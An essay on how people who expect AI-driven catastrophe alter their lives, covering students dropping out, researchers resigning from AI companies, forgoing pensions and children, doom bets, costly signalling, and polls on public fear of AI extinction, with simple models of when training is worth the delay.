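Students who leave university over AI risk are rare, even among those who take the danger seriously. In a 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates that Nikola Jurkovic helped to run, 40% thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Very few of them can have left, because Forbes would have reported more departures.

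In 2026 a Georgia Tech student who had just finished their first year posted *Arguments for and against me dropping out* on LessWrong. The student estimated that they had put 65% of their full effort into their studies in the first semester and 40% in the second, as organising AI safety activities took up more of their time. They expected to put in about 15% the next semester, enough for one class. They wanted more time for AI safety work and the freedom to move to Berkeley or Washington, where most of the field meets. But they worried that they lacked the maturity and knowledge to contribute to a hard problem, and admitted that their belief in short timelines was "pretty unprincipled". They planned to decide by 2027.

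The student pointed out that they wouldn't study at full effort if they stayed, so leaving would sacrifice less learning than it seemed. But this also weakens the case for leaving, because if school takes only 15% of the student's effort, dropping out frees only that 15% and still gives up the whole degree. One reader suggested switching to an easier subject that would take about 15 hours a week, because a degree is good insurance if AI develops more slowly than the student expects.

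### Fear of extinction or fear of unemployment?

Jurkovic, who has mourned the family he expects never to have, told Forbes he left college because he expected AI to automate jobs soon, a reason that would hold even if AI never hurt anyone. "If your career is about to be automated by the end of the decade," he said, each year of college is a year lost from a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six.

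It is easy to test with numbers. Suppose that automation will end all paid work in *N* years, and that a degree taking *d* more years multiplies earnings by *k*. Finishing it pays if

*k*(*N* − *d*) > *N*.

American workers with a bachelor's degree earn about two-thirds more than those who stopped at high school. At that premium, even with free tuition, a student starting a four-year degree comes out ahead only if automation is at least about ten years away. For a student with one year left, two and a half years is enough. On Jurkovic's 2025 forecast, starting a degree to earn more was a bad investment, but finishing one was usually sensible.

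The calculation probably overstates the value of the degree, because people who go to college might have earned more anyway. It also assumes that all paid work ends on one date. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes an economic model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold as AI spreads and crash only some years after it can do everything. If 1% of tasks always require a person, wages in the model never crash. He told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know which outcome was more likely.

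Predictions about particular jobs have also been wrong before. Todd points to radiologists, whom people have long expected AI to replace because it reads scans well. Their numbers and pay in America have risen, since they spend only about a third of their time on images. Fore (2026) reports in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* that Jad Tarifi, a former Google executive who founded an AI company, argues that these degrees take so long that AI will catch up before students graduate. Neither example shows what will happen to a student who qualifies in 2036.

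Many students fear both unemployment and death from AI. In *How do I plan my life*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 was considering dropping out because the job market looked bleak, but also wanted to help make AI safe and could not finish a PhD before 2031. A reply argued that a degree might become a more valuable signal, because employers will find it harder to tell applicants apart when AI helps them all do well on work tests. This is a good answer to the fear of unemployment, but it doesn't help someone who expects to be dead by 2031.

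Someone who mainly fears unemployment has reason to take the best-paid work they can get, while someone who mainly fears extinction might take a badly paid nonprofit job if the work could reduce the danger.

### Resigning from AI companies

People who build AI may think their own work adds to the danger. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation spread the warnings of September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He joined OpenAI in July 2023, moved to Anthropic in July 2026 and resigned about two months later. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He thought preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

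Coxon left for a reason similar to that of the French agronomists, who also refused to do work they thought harmful. He feared far greater harm because of his doom belief, but he could have resigned on the same principle even if he had thought doom much less likely. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, where his job is to reduce it. They seem to disagree less about the forecast than about whether a worried person can do more good inside the company. The career advice in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* doesn't settle this question, noting that some people would avoid such companies while others want worried people working at even the most reckless ones.

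Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI himself, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who once focused on long-term risks had already left (Nolan, 2025). He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts now get a lot of attention. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, wrote that when he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far.

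Mrinank Sharma comes closest to withdrawing. He left his safety job at Anthropic in February 2026, telling colleagues that "the world is in peril" and that he hoped to study poetry (Pring, in *Anthropic AI safety researcher says “world is in peril”* (2026)). His letter also mentioned crises other than AI. He gave up the kind of job that Blair left college to get. But a poetry degree is still training, and someone who expected to die before finishing it would have to want to study for its own sake.

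### When is long training worth the wait?

Suppose someone who wants to reduce the danger can start work now, or train for *T* years and then achieve *m* times as much each year. Their work can help only while a window of opportunity is open, and the window closes at a constant hazard rate *h*. The chance that it is still open after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). By starting now they can expect 1/*h* useful years. By training first they can expect e^(−*hT*)/*h*, each worth *m* times as much. Training is therefore the better choice if

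*m* > e^(*hT*).

If the window has a 50% chance of closing within *M* years, e^(*hT*) equals 2^(*T*/*M*). The table shows how many times more effective the training must make the people who take it.

| Median time until the window closes | 1 year of training | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 32 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
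| 20 years | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

To be worthwhile, a six-year PhD has to make a researcher 2.3 times as effective if the median timeline is five years, but only 1.2 times as effective if it is twenty. A single year of training is easy to justify unless the timeline is very short.

Extinction would end people's chance to influence AI, but so might governments settling the rules for AI, or AI becoming better than people at safety research. Someone who expects powerful AI soon but puts the chance of doom at 2% therefore faces the same time pressure as Nate Soares, though they may think less is at stake.

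The model leaves out several things that matter:

- *Training can itself be useful work.* If a PhD student achieves a share *u* of what they would have achieved in a job, the required multiple falls to *u* + (1 − *u*)e^(*hT*). For a student who is half as useful, 2.3 becomes about 1.65.
- *People also learn at work.* The fair comparison is with someone who has spent the same six years in a job, which makes a large *m* harder to reach.
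- *Careers end.* Over a forty-year career, the multiple for six years of training and a twenty-year median rises from 1.23 to 1.33, because training uses up working years even if the window stays open.
- *The danger may not be constant.* If the window will certainly close in five years, six years of training is useless however good it is.

An adviser at 80,000 Hours made a similar calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away. The adviser concluded that a six-year delay would leave a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact.

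That probably overstates how much value is lost by waiting. The 45% is the chance that the window is still open after six years, but someone who starts late would still have many useful years if AGI takes decades. The forecasters gave an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. By a rough count of expected useful years, a career that starts six years late keeps about 60% of its value, so the delay would have to raise impact by a factor of only about 1.7 to make up for the lost years.

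The adviser thought that people should worry more about whether a PhD suits them. Many PhD students do work close to a junior research job, and Collin Burns, for example, published an important paper in only his second year. Some careers also require a doctorate. But the adviser conceded that AGI is more likely to come soon if today's methods are enough to produce it, and that the most advanced models are harder to work on at universities.

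One reader objected that even if personal fit matters most, shorter timelines should raise the standard for doing a PhD, so that fewer people start one. This seems right, because the title's claim was reasonable for someone with a median timeline of twenty years, but hardly any PhD could make a person eight times as effective if the median is two years.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive gives students reasons both to start a PhD and to leave one. Dropping out of a PhD is much easier than getting into one from a job, which favours starting. But a student who waits for proof that AGI is near may get it too late to do anything useful, while one who leaves and finds that AGI is far away will still have time to go back.

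### The case for urgency

80,000 Hours, which is named after the length of a typical career, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI because there was a "window of opportunity" before laws and norms were fixed. It said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. In April 2026, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum joked in *Should 80,000 Hours rebrand to 10,000 Hours max* that the organization's homepage needed a countdown starting at about 9,247 hours, which is less than five years of full-time work. The member said they also found such timelines scary.

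Its actual advice is less frantic. In an interview recorded in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. AI companies might automate their own research within a couple of years and reach AGI by about 2030, bottlenecks might delay automated research until the early 2030s, or progress might stall for decades. He said most people "shouldn't just think it's three years or nothing".

Todd argued that the world would be least prepared if AGI arrived early, so each person working on the problem now may matter more. But he also argued that a new student can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might have ten or even a hundred times as much influence as a new graduate. He concluded that people, especially young people, should plan for somewhat longer timelines than the shortest ones.

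Suppose, for example, that the window is equally likely to close in three years or in thirty. Starting now gives an average of 16.5 useful years, and training for six years first gives 12, so training has to raise yearly impact by only 38% to make up the difference. If a year of work in the short scenario is worth ten times as much, training has to multiply yearly impact by 2.5. Todd's hundredfold gain would easily justify the training in either case, but it was a guess, and most people who enter government never become that influential.

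The organisation's written guide says that people under about 24 should usually build career capital (skills, contacts, credentials and savings), while those over about 30 should mostly use what they already have. It says that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is "probably a good deal". Under the constant-hazard model, this is true if the median time left is more than about 2.6 years. The guide assumes that useful work will continue for at least 4 and perhaps 15 years, including some years after AGI arrives. If exactly four years remain, the year of training slightly reduces total output, because three years at 1.3 times the normal rate produce only 3.9 years' worth of work, but if fifteen remain, it clearly increases output.

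Someone with experience can change direction faster. Qureshi (2026) summarises Todd's plan for doing it within months: take a short course, talk to people in the field, apply widely and complete a project to show employers. Operations, policy and communications jobs need no technical degree. Todd admits that many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants, and the guide recommends that everyone have a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer. Forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did when he spoke, which strengthens the case for people with useful skills to start now. For a first-year student, the earlier dates mostly mean less chance of helping in time by either route.

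### The case for keeping your plans

Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that most people should not let AI change their lives very much. The writer said that people have always been receptive to claims that the end is near, and that social media spreads gloom. The writer added that forecasting is very hard. Even careful trials of charity programmes often fail to replicate, so predictions about technology decades ahead deserve much less trust.

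The writer took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and divided it by five to allow for surprises. The result, 2%, is not far from an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or from an opioid overdose (about 1.5%). People know about those risks and still have children, go to college and pay into pensions.

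The division by five is hard to justify. Unforeseen events could make AI either more or less dangerous. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe also gives a 90% chance of avoiding it, and dividing both by five would leave 80% of the probability unaccounted for. The writer acknowledged that the method can't apply to every outcome at once, but gave no good reason for applying it to catastrophe and not to survival. A reader also pointed out that the essay mostly argues that the risk is low, so it offers little to someone who has thought carefully and still puts the risk at 50%.

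But its comparison with car crashes is useful. A 1% risk of dying on the road is a very good reason for some people to work on road safety, but no reason to skip college. The writer thought the same about AI and worked indirectly on its risks. So a low p(doom) weakens the case for withdrawing from ordinary life much more than the case for working to reduce the risk.

### Burnout and the way back

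One parent wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had expected AGI in about thirty years until 2020, when they began to expect it much sooner. At the time of the post, they spent two-thirds of their time working in San Francisco while their wife and child lived in Boston. If they had still thought AGI was decades away, they would probably have settled in Boston, even if they got less done. They had mostly returned to their usual level of happiness but felt small flashes of sadness every day.

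Another member sought counselling after their timelines shortened by about twenty years within a few months. They compared it to a terminal diagnosis that few people around them shared. Antidepressants helped. The member moved their career towards AI, but also kept saving for retirement and threw more parties. Blythe Pepino burnt out after less than two years of leading BirthStrike. These are individual stories, but they suggest a weakness in the case for urgency. Someone who works at an unsustainable pace for two years and then has to stop may achieve less, even over five years, than someone who keeps normal hours.

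Nobody appears to have followed people who changed careers because of a doom belief for long enough to compare them with similar people who didn't. The best substitute is a study of volunteers in the American civil rights movement. About two decades later, the sociologist Doug McAdam compared 212 people who had spent the summer of 1964 registering black voters in Mississippi with 118 who had been accepted but didn't go. Those who went remained more politically active, tended to earn less and were less likely to be married.

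Applicants who went and those who did not make a good comparison because both groups had been committed enough to apply, though those who went may already have cared less about money and convention. The volunteers did not expect the world to end, and they could see the movement succeed within a year or two. Someone who leaves college to prevent an AI catastrophe might find a lower income harder to accept at 45 if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

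How easily people can return to their old careers depends on what they did after leaving. Two years of AI safety work can teach programming or policy skills that other employers want, so 80,000 Hours is probably right that most people can go back. Climate activists who break the law may find it harder, since a conviction can keep them out of law or teaching.

Another risk of working in AI safety is depending on a small community. A person's employer, friends and housemates may all share the same forecast, which makes it harder to change one's mind. Funding can also come from very few donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did its charitable fund, which had promised grants to many people working on AI risk. Friends outside the field and several months' savings would protect against both problems.

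Students who leave college often intend to come back, but of the about 37 million working-age Americans who had left without a qualification by 2022, only 2.6% re-enrolled in the following academic year. Many had left because of money or family, so students from Harvard or MIT would probably find it easier to return. Still, a student who wants to work on AI safety can usually ask for a leave of absence, which frees as much time as dropping out and keeps their place open.

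## Do these sacrifices prove sincerity or persuade anyone?

Leaving MIT made Alice Blair's stated fear of AI more credible than words alone would have, because few students would give up a place there for a belief they were only pretending to hold. Such an act is a *costly signal*, which is credible evidence of a belief or trait because someone who lacked it would lose too much by faking it.

The economist Michael Spence used this idea in 1973 to explain why employers value difficult qualifications. A hard course is more of an ordeal for a lazy student than for a diligent one, so employers can learn from it who is diligent, even if the course teaches nothing useful. Expense isn't enough by itself. If the course were equally unpleasant for both students and the job equally attractive to both, the lazy one would be just as likely to finish. For a signal to work,

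cost to a sincere person < benefit of being believed < cost to a pretender.

### How one act can be both a hedge and a signal

Suppose someone who stops paying into a pension gains the equivalent of $50,000 in enjoyment now and loses $150,000 in old age. A person who is sure of living to old age would be $100,000 worse off. Someone who sees a 90% chance of dying in a catastrophe first would expect to lose only $15,000 in old age, and so to come out $35,000 ahead.

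This believer would stop saving even if nobody heard about it. But anyone who does hear about it has good reason to think the believer is sincere, because a pretender would have to give up $100,000 to do the same. Because a doom belief makes stopping cheaper for the believer than for a pretender, stopping can be both a hedge and a signal, although people often treat these as rival explanations.

With a 50% chance of catastrophe, the same person would lose $25,000 on average by not saving. They would need another reason to stop saving, and winning respect or attention for their cause might be enough. How soon they publicize the decision can help show whether that was their reason. Nate Soares stopped saving around 2016 and told The Atlantic about it nine years later, so publicity was probably not his main aim, though his colleagues may have known earlier.

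### How convincing is each choice?

| Choice | Who could make it cheaply without a doom belief? | Can others see it? | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having no children | People who don't want any | Yes, but not the reason | Only while they can still have or adopt a child |
| Not paying into a pension | People who are short of money or expect AI to make everyone rich | Only if they announce it | Yes, but they lose years of growth |
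| Leaving a degree | Students who are bored or have a good job offer | Yes | Often, especially after a leave of absence |

Forgoing children can be an enormous sacrifice, but only for someone who wants them, and outsiders can't easily tell who does. Most of the Americans who told Pew that they expected to stay childless said they just didn't want children, so a stranger could reasonably suspect the same of a birth striker. Blythe Pepino is more convincing because she said publicly that she wanted a family with her partner, though outsiders have only her word for it. Staying childless also becomes stronger evidence of sincerity with age, as the choice gets harder to reverse.

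Not saving for retirement is a weak signal of sincerity to the public. Readers have only Soares's word that he doesn't save, so the claim is about as easy to fake as the belief it is supposed to prove. His friends and family may know enough about his finances to find it more persuasive.

A university can confirm that a student has left, but Blair went from MIT to a job in the field she cared about, which might also have appealed to a student who was just tired of MIT. A leave of absence is weaker evidence of sincerity than dropping out because the student can return. In general, choices that are easy to reverse protect people better if their beliefs turn out to be wrong, but this also makes them weaker evidence of sincerity.

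### When other people start to believe

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people look for *credibility-enhancing displays*, acts that persuade observers of a belief because someone who didn't hold it would be unlikely to perform them. Someone who says a wild mushroom is safe becomes more persuasive by eating one. The display doesn't have to be a sacrifice, since the person loses nothing by eating the mushroom if they are right.

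When a churchgoer puts a lot of money in the collection plate, signalling theory explains why the others might trust him more and do business with him, while Henrich's theory explains why they might come to share his faith. They see how willingly he gives and conclude that he really expects a reward in heaven, which makes the reward easier for them to believe in and the giving easier to copy. One act can have both effects. Manvir Singh and Henrich found support for both theories in a 2020 study of religious leaders in Indonesia who kept demanding prohibitions.

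Something like this seems to have happened to tobyj, who began to doubt his own pension after hearing about the AI researchers who paid the minimum into theirs. Their behaviour was persuasive even without a new argument about AI, because they knew the field and seemed to be acting on what they knew.

A sincere person can still be wrong. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011, and hardly anyone could doubt that he meant it. Sacrifices by AI researchers deserve more weight than his because the researchers know more about the danger. The sacrifices themselves only help to show that the researchers are honest about what they know.

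### Should real believers borrow heavily?

Critics often treat the lack of sacrifice as evidence of insincerity. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the idea of extinction by AI is absurd. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he writes that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. The psychologist Paul Bloom had a similar suspicion about a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, the professor avoided the question.

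Whether Caplan is right depends on the odds. Partial belief in doom justifies only a partial cut in saving, and borrowing requires stronger belief still, because survivors have to repay with interest. Suppose that all the danger comes within five years, that a person will earn as much in the five years afterwards if they survive, and that they can borrow at 8% a year above inflation. With a risk aversion of 2 and no ordinary impatience, they should borrow:

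- nothing if they see a 10% chance of doom;
- a little under four months' pay at 50%;
- about twenty months' pay at 90%.

Caplan's charge therefore has some force against people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years. It has much less against Evan Hubinger, who has said only that he puts the risk above 10% within the next decade. Many people who fear AI are somewhere in between. For them, taking out a modest loan would be rational, and not doing so would be a small mistake.

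Believers also have other reasons not to go into debt. Some care more about preventing the catastrophe than about a last holiday, and a researcher with heavy debts might have to leave a badly paid safety job. A bank may refuse to lend on the scale Caplan has in mind. Most people also do what those around them do. Even people with a fatal illness apparently don't change their everyday spending much, and nobody concludes from this that they don't believe the diagnosis.

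Bloom's professor could have given any of these answers to explain why he still saved. He had nothing to lose by doing so, and avoiding the question made him less credible.

### Can anyone bet on the end of the world?

A bet seems a clearer test of sincerity than a way of life. Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, so the sceptic has to pay first. In January 2017 Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

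The bet shows very little about what Yudkowsky believes. He said it was not necessarily a strong statement of his views. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, while Caplan kept winning, so he jokingly proposed to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that the sum was trivial. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from an ordinary loan such as a mortgage, which also wouldn't have to be repaid if the world ended.

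Sumner's objection is serious. Doubling the money in thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, whatever their p(doom), because they wouldn't have to repay the bank if the world ended either. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction soon, accepted similar terms in 2026. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500 plus inflation if the world survives until 2030. That is an interest rate of at least 19% a year, much higher than most borrowers pay, so his bet is better evidence of strong belief than Yudkowsky's.

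But Colbourn had motives besides money. In 2024 he had made a larger bet, in which the other party gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of advanced AI, and Colbourn promised to pay back €20,000 plus inflation if he was still alive at the end of 2027. He said his major motive was to show he was serious. Some readers objected that a person who accepts poor odds for the sake of publicity makes bets less useful for measuring beliefs. They were right that the odds were poor, but a bet can still prove that someone is committed to a cause.

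Larger bets also need trust, because the sceptic may never get the money back if the believer spends it, but the believer can't use it if they have to set aside enough to repay the sceptic. Colbourn offered to go as high as $250,000 but struggled to find a way to guarantee payment, and he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract secured on his house.

People can avoid these problems by making bets that both sides expect to be alive to settle. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for them if they think the chance of such growth is above 20%, or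 somewhat higher if they expect money to matter less in a boom. People could bet in the same way on AI policy, such as whether the United States will halt data-centre construction before 2030.

A bet on growth can show whether someone means what they say about timelines, but it can't test a belief that AI will kill everyone. MacAskill's side could win the money even if the world turns out very well.

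### Five dollars now or $500 after Judgment Day

Fitzpatrick's date came from Harold Camping, a Californian preacher whose network, Family Radio, broadcast the prophecy. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment run before that date. The researchers offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 now and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later, when the date would have passed. They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the return of Christ but had not accepted Camping's date.

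Most of the Adventists were willing to wait for a few dollars more, but nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5 even when the alternative was $500. Taking $5 now makes purely financial sense only if a person thinks there is less than about a 1% chance of being able to use the $500. The comparison with the Adventists makes it unlikely that ordinary impatience or a general suspicion that the researchers wouldn't pay explains the result.

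An important advantage of this design over a doom bet is that the researchers bore the whole cost, so nobody had to trust the believers to repay anything.

The followers may still have been less certain than they seemed. Augenblick and colleagues compare faith to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. A follower with private doubts might have turned down even $500 later for fear that choosing it would show a lack of faith and endanger his soul. The experiment also involved only a few dozen people.

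A similar test could show whether people who fear AI act on the odds they give. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction before the later payment should want that payment to be about twice as large as a comparable person who expects no catastrophe would. At 10%, it should be only 11% larger. Researchers could probably detect the first difference but would struggle to detect the second, because people vary so much in patience. Researchers would also have to ask why someone wanted the money early, since a person who expects AI to make everyone rich would make the same choice. They should keep the answers private, because a well-known pessimist might take the early payment to avoid embarrassment.

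The test would be much less useful for beliefs about climate change. Someone who expects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 still expects money to buy food and shelter in 2036, so they have no reason to refuse a larger payment then. Only those who expect civilisation to collapse within ten years would answer differently. The test would not detect the beliefs of the many people who fear more for their children than for themselves.

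### Do audiences listen to people who make sacrifices?

The best experiments on this question are about home energy use. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to read about a talk by a leading climate researcher who recommended saving energy and supported one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. In half of the versions he had a modest home with efficient appliances, and in the others he had a large home and a high energy bill.

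On a scale from −1 to +1, readers gave the frugal researcher an average credibility of 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07. Support for the government policy he recommended differed much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the difference for renewable energy was too small to be statistically reliable.

Their earlier study, *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, also found that a researcher's large footprint made readers less willing to save energy themselves. But in another experiment, a researcher who had cut his flights or home energy use regained the lost credibility, even if the change was only partial.

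Participants were more liberal than the American public, and they reported opinions about an imaginary man immediately after reading about him. Field evidence supports the same conclusion. Testing Henrich's theory, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues reported in 2018 that volunteers promoting solar panels in Connecticut recruited about 63% more households if they had installed panels themselves. Those volunteers may also have been more enthusiastic or better informed, but the team's experiments supported the idea that the volunteers' example mattered.

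Bigger sacrifices do not necessarily persuade more people. The frugal researcher gave up little and asked his audience to do the same. Birth strikers made a far more painful sacrifice, and they asked their audience to put pressure on governments rather than join them. Attari and colleagues did not test a researcher who had given up having children. One of the six policies in their study was to stabilise the population, partly by making education cheaper for parents who stopped at two children. It attracted the least support, and advocating it slightly reduced the researcher's credibility. This is a reason to expect trouble for any climate message involving births, and many people did mistake BirthStrike for a campaign against overpopulation.

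Some people also dislike those who choose to have no children. In a 2017 experiment by the psychologist Leslie Ashburn-Nardo, American students read about a married person who had chosen to have either two children or none. They judged the childless person less fulfilled than the parent and reported more moral outrage at the choice to have none. The description gave no reason for the choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a climate motive would make readers more sympathetic or more hostile.

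A large sacrifice can make a cause look fanatical. Fitzpatrick's advertisements convinced people that he was sincere, and many of them laughed at him. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found in 2020 that extreme protests, such as blocking roads, reduced support for a movement because observers felt they had little in common with the protesters. Refusing a pension inconveniences nobody else, so it should provoke a milder reaction, but it can still make a person seem strange. An official who learns that an adviser has spent his retirement savings on a bunker may stop taking his advice. People who want to influence governments therefore have a reason to live conventionally even if they expect doom, though Caplan would count that against them.

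How a sacrifice affects people probably depends on how close they already are to sharing the belief behind it. Friends and colleagues who respect someone like Soares may take his empty retirement account as a reason to worry. A stranger who finds the idea ridiculous will find it easier to conclude that something is wrong with Soares.

Jacob Coxon's resignation comes closest to a test on the general public, because he gave up a sought-after job and millions of people heard about it. In a POLITICO poll conducted by Public First the following week, about half of Americans said the AI leaders issuing warnings genuinely believed them. The question wasn't specifically about Coxon, and many of those leaders had stayed in their jobs.

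### Many believers, few sacrifices

Polls suggest that tens of millions of Americans think AI could end humanity. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The POLITICO poll of September 2026 found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this someday. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned.

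Very few people seem to act on these answers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts them with a London march that drew about 300 people and that its organisers called the largest ever about AI safety. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because the march was in a different country from the polls and took place in February, more than six months before Coxon's warning. But there is no sign of Americans giving up pensions or parenthood in numbers close to those in the polls.

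One explanation is that people don't mean what they tell pollsters. Saying that AI will destroy humanity requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't prove that someone believes it. Politics may also influence the answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. President Trump has dismissed the danger, and some liberals may be exaggerating their concern or, less often, lying about it to express distrust of him or of technology companies.

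Low confidence seems a better explanation. The 63% in the POLITICO poll combines the 17% of respondents who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw only a moderate one. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), is more alarming than these answers justify. The Express Tribune's, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is closer to them. "Someday" also sets no deadline. A person who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2300 doesn't hold a doom belief and has no reason to stop saving.

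The clearest measure of the gap is a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the survey, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, did not name AI.

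Powerlessness can't easily explain that result. It is a good reason not to march, since one more marcher is unlikely to change what an AI company does, but a voter can name AI as an important issue without spending time or money or having any hope of success. Still, "don't care" in the headline probably goes too far. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Someone whose rent has just gone up may sincerely expect extinction in the distant future and still put the cost of living first.

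Powerlessness fits the other polls better, since people support action that someone else would take. Quinnipiac University found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. These answers required as little of respondents as the others, but they are at least consistent with a moderate fear of catastrophe.

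Sensible hedging explains why people who take the risk seriously still save for retirement and have children. It doesn't explain why they skip protests, since joining a march doesn't require giving up a pension. People probably avoid the larger sacrifices mostly because they are unsure the disaster will happen or expect it to be far off, and they often stay away from protests because they feel powerless. Insincerity is hard to rule out, but a parent who puts the risk at 10%, keeps saving and supports safety standards is behaving much as a sincere person would.
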